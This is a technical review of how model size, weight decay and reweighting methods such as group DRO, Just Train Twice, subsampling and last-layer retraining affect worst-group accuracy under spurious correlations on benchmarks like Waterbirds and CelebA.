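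The Waterbirds experiment also shows that the harm can occur without worse image features, because all the classifiers used the same ResNet-18 output and differed only in how many random features they could combine.

### When does extra size do harm?

Sagawa and colleagues used the simulation to find which properties of the data matter. The simulated data had 3,000 training examples, 10% of them in minority groups. Each example had 100 core features, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to the spurious attribute plus noise of variance 1. Averaging the 100 core features reduces the noise variance to 1, so a classifier that used only that average would have 16% error in every group. As on Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers on random features.

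The best model was small but not the smallest, because a classifier with very few random features can't make good use of the core features. Beyond the best size, worst-group error rose and leveled off at around 55%. For these larger models, the simplified linear model behind the 2020 theorem gave similar errors when its noise levels matched those of the simulation.

They then changed the data in three ways. When they replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also beat every small one when the majority and minority groups were the same size. Finally, they varied the noise in the spurious features while leaving the core features unchanged. Small models did better than large ones only if the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones, as measured by the ratio of their noise variances.

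Larger networks therefore had worse worst-group accuracy only when most of the data followed the correlation and the spurious features were informative enough. Both conditions reduce the weight norm needed to use the spurious features and memorize the exceptions, relative to the norm needed to use the core features. Average error improved with size in every case, so it did not reveal the harm.

Making the spurious features more informative barely affected the small models, because they relied mainly on the core features. Increasing the share of majority-group examples made both small and large models worse.

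### Changing size and penalty together

A strong L2 penalty lowers worst-group error in large models trained with reweighting. To test whether it also removes their disadvantage relative to smaller models, Sagawa and colleagues trained models of every size with λ = 0.1, a penalty strong enough that even the large models no longer fit all their training data.

On CelebA and in the simulation, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error at λ = 0.1, but on Waterbirds, larger models seemed to do better. Raising λ to 10 made large models better than small ones in the simulation too, at least in the range of sizes tested. Sagawa and colleagues did not try a series of penalties on CelebA, because each one would have needed its own learning rate. They trained a whole network only on CelebA, so the evidence that a strong enough penalty can reverse the effect of size comes entirely from linear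 classifiers on random features.

In those classifiers, worst-group error leveled off as the number of features grew, at a value that depended on λ. The paper cautions that these values might converge in still larger models. We would expect this if the random features keep their scale as their number grows, because each example's feature vector then gets longer and a smaller change in the weights is enough to memorize the example. A fixed λ would therefore penalize memorization less as the model grows, so λ would have to increase to keep the same effect.

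With 10,000 features and penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100, average error was lowest with almost no penalty, while worst-group error was lowest with a strong one.

At every model size, average-loss training with a strong penalty had worst-group error similar to or higher than with a weak penalty or none. Small models and strongly penalized models fail under average-loss training for the same reason.

### Larger models trained on average loss

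Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied average-loss training in much more detail. They trained three families of image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and the language model BERT at several depths or widths until the networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others from random ones. The tasks were Waterbirds, CelebA hair color, MultiNLI, and a second CelebA task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious attribute.

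Larger size did not clearly harm the worst group in any of these series. Pretrained models got steadily better with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, for example, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference for pretrained models on the two CelebA tasks, or on any task when the networks started from random weights.

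This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the objective is different. Pham and colleagues also repeated the 2020 designs with average-loss training, varying the width of ResNet10 on CelebA and the number of random features on Waterbirds. Worst-group error fell somewhat as the models grew, then stayed around 50%. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that average-loss training failed at every size.

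The improvement in pretrained models is new, but it may not come from size itself. A larger pretrained network can memorize more, but it has usually also learned better features from its pretraining data. If those features make the bird easier to recognize, the network can use the core feature with less weight and less memorization. The 2020 Waterbirds experiment kept the image features fixed and changed only the classifier, while Pham and colleagues changed both. Size had no clear effect in the experiments that started from random weights, which also suggests that pretraining accounts for much of the gain. The cat and dog experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests the same.

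Even if increasing model size does no harm, worst-group accuracy can still be low. Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for average-loss training of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA hair color and 67.5% on MultiNLI, which are 10 to 45 points below those of group DRO in the 2019 experiments. They recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO when they are available. Every model in a series also used the same learning rate and weight decay, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

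### Does the failure lie in the final layer?

A network can misclassify minority examples even when its internal features contain enough information to classify them correctly. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) tested this in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* by training large networks to minimize average loss and correcting them afterward.

Menon and colleagues tried two corrections. The first froze the network and retrained only its final layer, for instance on a sample with fewer examples from the dominant groups. This works only if the frozen features still separate the core feature from the spurious one. The second left the whole network unchanged and set a separate classification threshold on its score for each value of the spurious attribute. Their slides show that the score distributions of different groups were consistently shifted relative to one another, which is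 why moving the threshold can help.

In the worked example, such a correction raises minority accuracy from almost zero to 84% and lowers majority accuracy from almost 100% to 84%, without changing the model. The least-norm model gives a new example a score of 0.76 times the spurious feature plus 0.16 times the core feature. Setting the threshold to +0.76 when the spurious attribute is +1 and −0.76 when it is −1 cancels out the spurious feature. The prediction then depends only on the sign of the core feature, which is right 84% of the time in every group.

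On the benchmarks, both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. With a correction, larger networks could have both lower average error and lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Later last-layer experiments by Izmailov and colleagues are consistent with this.

The large models in the 2020 paper did make more errors on the worst group, and anyone using them without correction would have had those errors. But the finding by Menon and colleagues means that high worst-group error in a large network isn't evidence that it failed to learn the core feature.

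The corrections need information that an ordinary user may lack. Separate thresholds require the spurious attribute of every test example, so a user of a Waterbirds classifier would have to specify whether each new photograph shows land or water. Retraining the final layer doesn't require this attribute at test time, but it still requires examples labeled by group so that the groups can be balanced.

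### Class balance changes the effect of size

A dataset can have classes of unequal size as well as groups of unequal size. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond person, and CivilComments has 7.9 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing the classes, which requires no group labels, often determines whether a larger model does better on the worst group.

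They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 image networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4.4 to 109 million, without early stopping. In some runs, they left the classes unbalanced. In others, they discarded examples from the larger class, sampled the smaller class more often, or gave it more weight in the loss. They also tried a mixture, discarding some of the larger class and then sampling the two classes equally often.

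With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. In the thesis *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, coauthor Zhang (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the mixture method rose from 69.2% in the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% in the largest. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. Zhang reports a drop of more than 10% in some cases, and the decline was most severe on CivilComments.

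No balancing method worked on every dataset. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the smaller class more often helped early in training, as did giving it more weight, but with either method worst-group accuracy later fell to about the level of unbalanced training. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because training repeats those examples so often. The drop resembles Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of class weights fades as training continues.

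Discarding examples creates a different problem on Waterbirds, where it cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 and lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, because they are in the smaller class, which loses no examples.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, the benefit of size became much larger. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend. Their ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve with size on CelebA, so the effect of size also depends on the type of network.

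Their largest gain from size, up to 40 points, came in models that never reached 100% training accuracy, mainly BERT on MultiNLI. The theory roughly predicts this, since a model that can't memorize the exceptions has to get them right some other way. But the largest BERT fit the training data almost perfectly, with a training loss of around 0.01, and the smallest probably had trouble learning the task at all. Much of the gain may therefore have come from larger models being better at a hard language task in general.

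LaBonte and colleagues contrast their findings with the 2020 paper, which they say trained ResNet-18 networks on average loss with unbalanced classes, but its CelebA networks were ResNet-10s trained with group reweighting. The two studies therefore differ in objective, starting weights and type of network. The later study limits how widely the 2020 finding applies rather than overturning it, but does show that increasing model size can lower worst-group accuracy even in pretrained models trained on average loss, which Pham and colleagues had not seen.

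Theoretical results also depend on the data. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyzes a regression problem with two groups and finds that overparameterization generally improves minority performance or keeps it stable. A minority group doesn't have to be one where a spurious correlation fails, and in the 2020 simulation, large models also did better once the spurious features were removed.

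### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Measurements on newer and larger models show no consistent effect of size. The broadest study, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tests 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models are not trained on the benchmark, and they classify each image by selecting the best match from several text descriptions.

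On CelebA, larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48. On UrbanCars, the correlation was only 0.05. UrbanCars shows urban and country types of car and has two spurious attributes, the background (urban or country) and a nearby object (such as a traffic light or a cow).

Larger models often have better training data too, so the study also compared models that differed only in size. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was an average of 0.6 points lower for the larger models. On UrbanCars, it was an average of 4.2 points lower, as mentioned in the first section, but this is weak evidence that size does harm because the results varied widely. Of the 26 comparisons, 12 favored the larger model and 13 the smaller, and the changes ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. Their standard deviation, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 24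 points.

The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images in which the background and the nearby object both fit the type of car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Larger models therefore seem to improve mostly on images where these cues fit the car. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy about equally in both kinds of image (0.53 and 0.54).

Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes the whole gap to filtering, although the averages don't control for network type.

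Vision-language models also rely on spurious correlations when they answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 spurious patterns, and even the best models of the time often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that the models had not seen in training, but it lowered overall performance.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama language models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after further training on data containing spurious correlations. In one instruction-following task with a 90% spurious ratio, the largest model scored slightly lower than the other two after supervised fine-tuning (31.4%, compared with 33.4% and 33.8%). It scored slightly higher after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers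 (38.2%, compared with 37.2% and 35.8%). These figures are overall accuracies, not worst-group accuracies.

*FLUKE* (2025) measures a related problem, how much small changes to the text of math problems affect a model. Llama 3.1 was much more robust with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but increasing the size to 405 billion gave no further improvement on average. Negation remained difficult, with scores for lack of robustness of 22%, 17% and 18% at the three sizes, while the scores for spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%.

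None of these studies varies model size while training with group weights, so they can't confirm or refute the 2020 result at modern scale. The vision-language models in the UrbanCars test had not trained on the benchmark, so they could not have memorized its exceptions. The harm found in 2020 depends on fitting the training data almost perfectly, which is much easier when fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand examples than when pretraining it on billions.

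## Does a strong penalty help when the groups are not labelled?

In the experiments where a strong penalty helped, the training objective gave extra weight to known minority groups. Most datasets come without group labels, so people who train on them have to minimize the average loss or guess which examples are exceptions to the spurious correlation. A strong penalty can raise worst-group accuracy in both cases, but most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that used group labels to choose the penalty's strength.

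### Where group labels come in

Reweighting and group DRO use group labels in the training loss. Other methods train without them, but researchers still use group-labelled validation data to choose the λ, learning rate and stopping time that give the highest worst-group accuracy. In the hardest setting, group labels are available only for the final test.

Labelling only the validation set takes less work. It has 1,199 images in Waterbirds, about a quarter as many as the training set, and 19,867 in CelebA, about an eighth as many. But someone still has to know what the spurious attribute is.

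Recent papers still depend on this distinction. *SAGE* (2026) sorts its results by whether a method uses group labels in training, in validation or in neither. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. *NeuronTune* (2025) targets the setting with no group labels at all.

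### A wider search for average-loss training

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and a pretrained BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Weight decay ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 1, the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the batch size from 2 to 128 for images and 2 to 32 for text. They ran each combination five times and chose the best combination and epoch by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.

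Worst-group test accuracy came out as follows, in percent:

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
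| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

(Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes or groups instead of changing the weights.)

Average-loss training did far better on images than in 2019, when its default runs reached 41.1% on CelebA and 60.0% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, its five best combinations all used a weight decay of 0.1, 1,000 times the usual value. On Waterbirds, the five best used widely varying values, and the top one used 0.001. A strong penalty did not help on text. The five best combinations on MultiNLI all used 10⁻⁴, the smallest value in the search, and those on CivilComments used values close to it.

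Group DRO's best run on CelebA also used a weight decay of only 10⁻⁴, although it stopped after about 15 of the 60 epochs. This is the opposite of the 2019 results, in which group DRO needed regularization and average-loss training did worse with it.

### Why did the 2019 experiments find the opposite?

Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings using group labels, but that alone does not explain their results. Sagawa and colleagues did the same in their benchmark comparison, and average-loss training still reached only 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. Selection by worst-group accuracy helps only if the search includes good settings.

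On CelebA, the earlier search probably missed the better settings because it paired each penalty with a single learning rate, so it tried λ = 0.1 only with a rate of 10⁻⁵. The best run in the later search combined the same penalty with a rate of 10⁻⁴, and the other four in the top five used 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. The product of learning rate and penalty was therefore at least ten times larger than in the strong-penalty run of 2019. Batch size and very early stopping can't explain the difference, because the batch size was 128 in both cases and the best run lasted about 40 epochs.

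Sagawa and colleagues used only learning rates at which training was stable, which may have excluded this combination. If so, the result fits Puli and colleagues' suggestion that some instability is useful, but Idrissi and colleagues did not test this.

Waterbirds needs another explanation, because the best run there had a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 10⁻³, and their product, 10⁻⁷, is the same as in the default run of 2019. The biggest change was in the batch size, which fell from 128 to 4. Small batches make each training step noisier, and they also add noise to batch normalization, which would compute its statistics from only four images.

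An informal comparison also suggests that batch size matters. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues searched the same three pairs of learning rate and penalty as Sagawa and colleagues, using the same code for average-loss training. On CelebA, both teams used batches of 128 and got almost the same worst-group accuracy, 47.2% and 47.8%. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used smaller batches of 64 and got 72.6%, compared with 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues. Chance could account for part of that gap.

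The 2019 result therefore holds for the settings used in those runs, but it doesn't show that a strong penalty always harms average-loss training. In the later work, Idrissi and colleagues varied all the settings together, so we can't tell from their search how much of the gain on CelebA came from weight decay.

### How much the labels and the regularization contribute

Idrissi and colleagues then measured what happened when they took away one advantage at a time. First they chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Separately, they considered only runs with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and no early stopping. The table shows the worst-group accuracy lost, averaged over the four datasets:

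| Method | Best worst-group accuracy (%) | Points lost when tuned by average accuracy | Points lost with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 73.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
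| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 |

Group labels helped more in validation than in training. Group DRO averaged 65.6% with labels only in training, while average-loss training averaged 73.5% with labels only in validation. The first case is somewhat artificial, because someone with a labeled training set could hold some of it out for validation. The second is realistic, and it suggests that someone who can label only a few thousand examples should use them to choose settings.

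With weak regularization, average-loss training lost 9.4 points, almost as much as the 10.3 points group DRO lost. Regularization can therefore help even when the loss ignores groups. But this test removed strong weight decay and early stopping together, so some or all of the 9.4 points may be due to the stopping time. Group subsampling was the exception among the methods that use group labels in training, losing only 1.5 points.

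### Training twice

Just Train Twice tries to find the exceptions without group labels. It takes advantage of the fact that a regularized network trained on average loss tends to misclassify the minority examples, even in its own training set. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network on average loss for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
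3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set k times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this new set, again on average loss.

High training error on the minority was a problem in the 2019 experiments, but here it identifies the examples that need more weight. If the first network fit every training example, the error set would be empty.

Liu and colleagues used the same penalty for both networks. They selected λ = 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA by search, the same strong values as for group DRO. The penalty probably helped in both stages, first by making the exceptions harder to fit and then by preserving the effect of their extra weight. On Waterbirds they trained the first network for 60 epochs and set k to 100. On CelebA they trained it for one epoch and set k to 50.

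They compared the method with two others that use no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the mean loss over whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased toward easy examples, and gives more weight to the examples that the biased one finds hard. With settings chosen on labeled validation data, worst-group accuracy was as follows, in percent:

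| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels in training) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over average-loss training, closing about three quarters of the gap to group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy, most on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

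Just Train Twice looks less impressive in the wider search by Idrissi and colleagues. It beat average-loss training by only 0.6 points on average, and all of that gain came from CivilComments. The gap was small mainly because their average-loss training was much better tuned. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Just Train Twice, which has two more settings to tune but got the same 50 attempts.

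### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19% of the set. From the rates that Liu and colleagues report, the set must have had about 260 images. Just over half were waterbirds on water, a majority group, and about a quarter were landbirds on water.

By the same arithmetic, repeating these images 100 times raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 16% of the training data, and lowers the share of images whose background matches the bird from 95% to about 61%. This makes the correlation much weaker without anyone labeling the backgrounds.

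The waterbirds on water seem to be in the error set because waterbirds are the rarer class, and including them helps. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method therefore works mostly by changing the balance between groups, and it matters little which images it picks within each group.

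It matters that the error set stays fixed. Liu and colleagues tried updating it during the second training, using the second network's own mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they updated it every 10. CVaR DRO changes its selection at every step, which may be why it did worse. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in CVaR DRO's selection varied between 1% and 10% during training.

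### Dependence on validation labels

Liu and colleagues also chose the settings by average validation accuracy, without using group labels. The worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice then dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of these lower accuracies are below what average-loss training achieved when the validation data had group labels. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure also dropped sharply. Selecting by average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, removing the regularization these methods need.

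The labeled validation set can be small. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth was enough, though that is 993 images. A small sample works better on Waterbirds because the validation set has an even split of backgrounds, so 119 of its images include about 13 waterbirds on land, compared with one or two in a random sample of 119 training images.

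### Why tuning by average loss favors the proxy

Average accuracy is a poor guide partly because the minority groups are too small to affect it much.

Another reason is the one Bombari and Mondelli found in linear regression, where the λ with the lowest test loss leaves the model partly reliant on the spurious feature. Their formula is easiest to follow with just one core feature and one spurious feature. Suppose both have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the true weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. The fitted weights are then approximately

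core: (1 + τ − ρ²) / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

spurious: ρτ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²),

where τ is an adjusted version of λ that is larger when data are scarce and approaches λ when they are plentiful. Their measure of reliance equals ρ times the spurious weight here. For ρ = 0.9, the formulas give:

| τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance | Spurious weight relative to core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
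| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 88% |

The L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smaller for two moderate weights on correlated features than for one large weight on the core feature. Reliance on the spurious feature peaks at τ = 0.44 and then falls as the whole output shrinks, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising toward 90%.

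The table also helps explain the trade-off with test loss. A small penalty keeps the model from fitting noise in the labels, and this benefit grows in proportion to τ. The error added by the wrong weights grows only with τ², since the spurious feature makes up for most of what the model loses on the core feature. At τ = 0.1, the wrong weights add 0.015 to the mean squared error on data like the training data. If the two features became independent, the same weights would add 0.126, more than eight times as much. This larger increase would not show up on a validation set drawn from the training distribution.

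Bombari and Mondelli proved the general result for Gaussian data whose core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, with far more examples than weights. They saw a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits whose color was correlated with the digit. In photographs of boats and trucks, they kept λ fixed and varied how easily a linear model could learn the background. Models relied more on backgrounds that were easier to learn, and their test loss was also lower.

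According to this theory, a weight decay of 0.1 should not have helped average-loss training on CelebA. But the theory covers a linear model and may not apply to a ResNet-50, where weight decay mostly changes the effective learning rate of the normalized layers.

### Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy is an alternative to average accuracy for selecting models. It is the accuracy on the class, for example blond or not blond, that the model classifies least well, so it requires only class labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that selection by worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective without group information. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy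 when there are no group labels.

It probably works on the usual benchmarks because the worst group tends to belong to the smaller class. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images in CelebA but 5.7% of the blond ones, so errors on them lower accuracy on the blond class about six times as much as they lower average accuracy.

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy can fail when the proxy works equally well in every class. A classifier that used only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95% on the Waterbirds training set, but 50% on the validation set, where the backgrounds are evenly split. Anyone who selects models on that validation set therefore benefits from the balancing, even if they never look at the group labels.

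This also complicates the results of methods that use no group labels. *SAGE* lists DISC as using no group labels in training or validation and reaching a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, close to the 89.9% it lists for group DRO. A naturally skewed validation set would be a harder test.

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy has its own drawback, even when the group labels are available. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, including worst-case precision. A class's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. For instance, a model that predicts "blond" for more people will correctly classify more of the blond men, but more of its "blond" predictions will be wrong.

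### Weight decay when people mark the irrelevant features

Instead of labeling groups, people can mark the parts of each input that the model should ignore. A method called "right for the right reasons" then adds two penalties to the average loss. One discourages the output from changing when the marked pixels change, and the other is an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested this and several related methods. One dataset was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch matches the digit in training but not in testing. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with average-loss training and 85.4% with the "right for the right reasons" method.

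Ghitu and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall when they provided masks for fewer of the training images. With all other settings fixed, accuracy hardly changed in any method that used weight decay. They then varied weight decay together with the share of images that had masks. On Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy in most methods dropped as weight decay moved away from its tuned value in either direction, but didn't depend on the share of images with masks. On a harder dataset of skin images with colored patches, masks mattered somewhat more, but they still concluded that weight decay was one of the most critical settings there, along with the strength of the mask penalty.

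The exception was Ghitu and colleagues' own method, Cert-R4, which limits how much the model's sensitivity to the masked pixels can vary over a range of changes to those pixels. It reached 94.7% on Decoy MNIST without any weight decay, and adding some made little difference. It failed only when there were no masks. They consider it an advantage that Cert-R4 doesn't need weight decay, because weight decay can't distinguish between features and also makes the core ones harder to learn.

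Their findings suggest that weight decay accounts for part of the success that earlier papers credited to the masks. It is unclear how much, because the average-loss baseline used no regularization. A run with tuned weight decay and no masks would have shown how much the penalty helps on its own.

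## What improves worst-group accuracy without a strong penalty?

A strong L2 penalty makes it harder for a network to memorize the exceptions to a spurious correlation. Other methods change the training data, the last layer, the loss or the memorization itself, and some come close to or beat group DRO with a strong penalty. The L2 penalty is therefore one of several ways to prevent easy memorization, although some of the alternatives also include regularization.

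### Discarding most of the majority

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest one and then trains on the average loss. On CelebA this leaves 1,387 images per group, or 3.4% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best network trained on all the data with reweighting was a small one, with errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size on worst-group error. On CelebA, on Waterbirds and in their simulation, larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error.

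Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but only subsampling works in a large model. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Weighting an example by 3 is the same as including it three times. The least-norm solution has to satisfy one margin condition per training example, so the extra copies only repeat a condition that already applies, while discarding an example removes its condition.

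Suppose we discard 900 of the majority examples in the worked example from the earlier sections, leaving 50 majority and 50 minority examples. The memorization needed with a weight of 0.9 on the spurious feature barely changes, from 190 to 181, because nearly all of it came from the minority. The memorization needed with the core feature alone falls from 500 to 50, because the model has to correct that feature's noise on 100 examples instead of 1,000. If we use expected values for that noise, the least-norm fit now puts no weight on the spurious feature and classifies 84% of new examples correctly in every group, whereas the fit to all the data got almost none of the new minority examples right.

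The wider search by Idrissi and colleagues supports this account in deep networks, since weak regularization harmed group subsampling far less than group reweighting.

Subsampling needs a group label for every training example, and it discards data, leaving only 224 images on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues note that large models and large datasets both lower average error, but low worst-group error seemed to require giving up one of them.

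### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, avoid most of that waste by balancing only the data for the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on average loss, using all the training data.
2. Build a small balanced dataset from held-out examples, keeping the whole of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
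3. Replace the network's last layer with a new one, fitted to the balanced data by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. Repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

To find out whether the earlier layers already represent the core feature, as this requires, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain gray background. Worst-group accuracy was as follows, in percent:

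| Training images | Ordinary test images | Gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network that had never seen an exception still recognized birds almost as well as one trained without any backgrounds. It had learned the core feature, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The worked example also adds one term for each feature, so lowering the weight on one term is enough to fix the predictions.

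These networks had some regularization. Their learning rate of 10⁻³ and weight decay of 10⁻² multiply to 10⁻⁵, the same product as in the strong-penalty Waterbirds run of 2019. But weight decay probably didn't produce the good features, since Izmailov and colleagues later found that a CelebA network trained without it did better after last-layer retraining.

Pretraining is a more serious alternative explanation, because ImageNet weights already encode many features useful for recognizing birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a smaller network from random weights on images made of two halves. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half determined the label and was harder to classify, with classes such as coat versus dress or car versus truck. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the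 core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

When the halves always agreed, the original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but a new last layer could recover the core feature in the easier versions of the task. Some of this recovery is due to general-purpose features. A network trained only on the 0s and 1s reached 92.1% on coats and dresses once it had a new last layer, about the same as the network that had seen both halves. When the bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9 instead, the network that had seen both halves reached 99%, compared with 92% for the one trained only on the 0s and 1s. So networks can sometimes learn a core feature that they don't need for the training task.

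Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each benchmark.

### How much the last layer's own penalty matters

Without a penalty, the new last layer could also memorize the balanced dataset, using irrelevant features to fit every image, because it has more input features than training images. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, while the balanced dataset has 532 images on Waterbirds (four groups of 133) and 728 on CelebA (four groups of 182).

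The ℓ1 penalty is meant to prevent this. It penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and drops the corresponding features. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the penalty as strong and report that both it and the averaging over ten subsets are important for good results. The method therefore still uses a strong norm penalty, but on balanced data, where the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. Penalizing large weights doesn't favor the spurious feature there, so the penalty can suppress memorization without the harm it did under average-loss training.

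The balanced dataset could be much smaller in practice. Holstege and colleagues use a Waterbirds validation set that has the same skew as the training set and contains only 13 waterbirds on land. Balancing it would leave 52 images.

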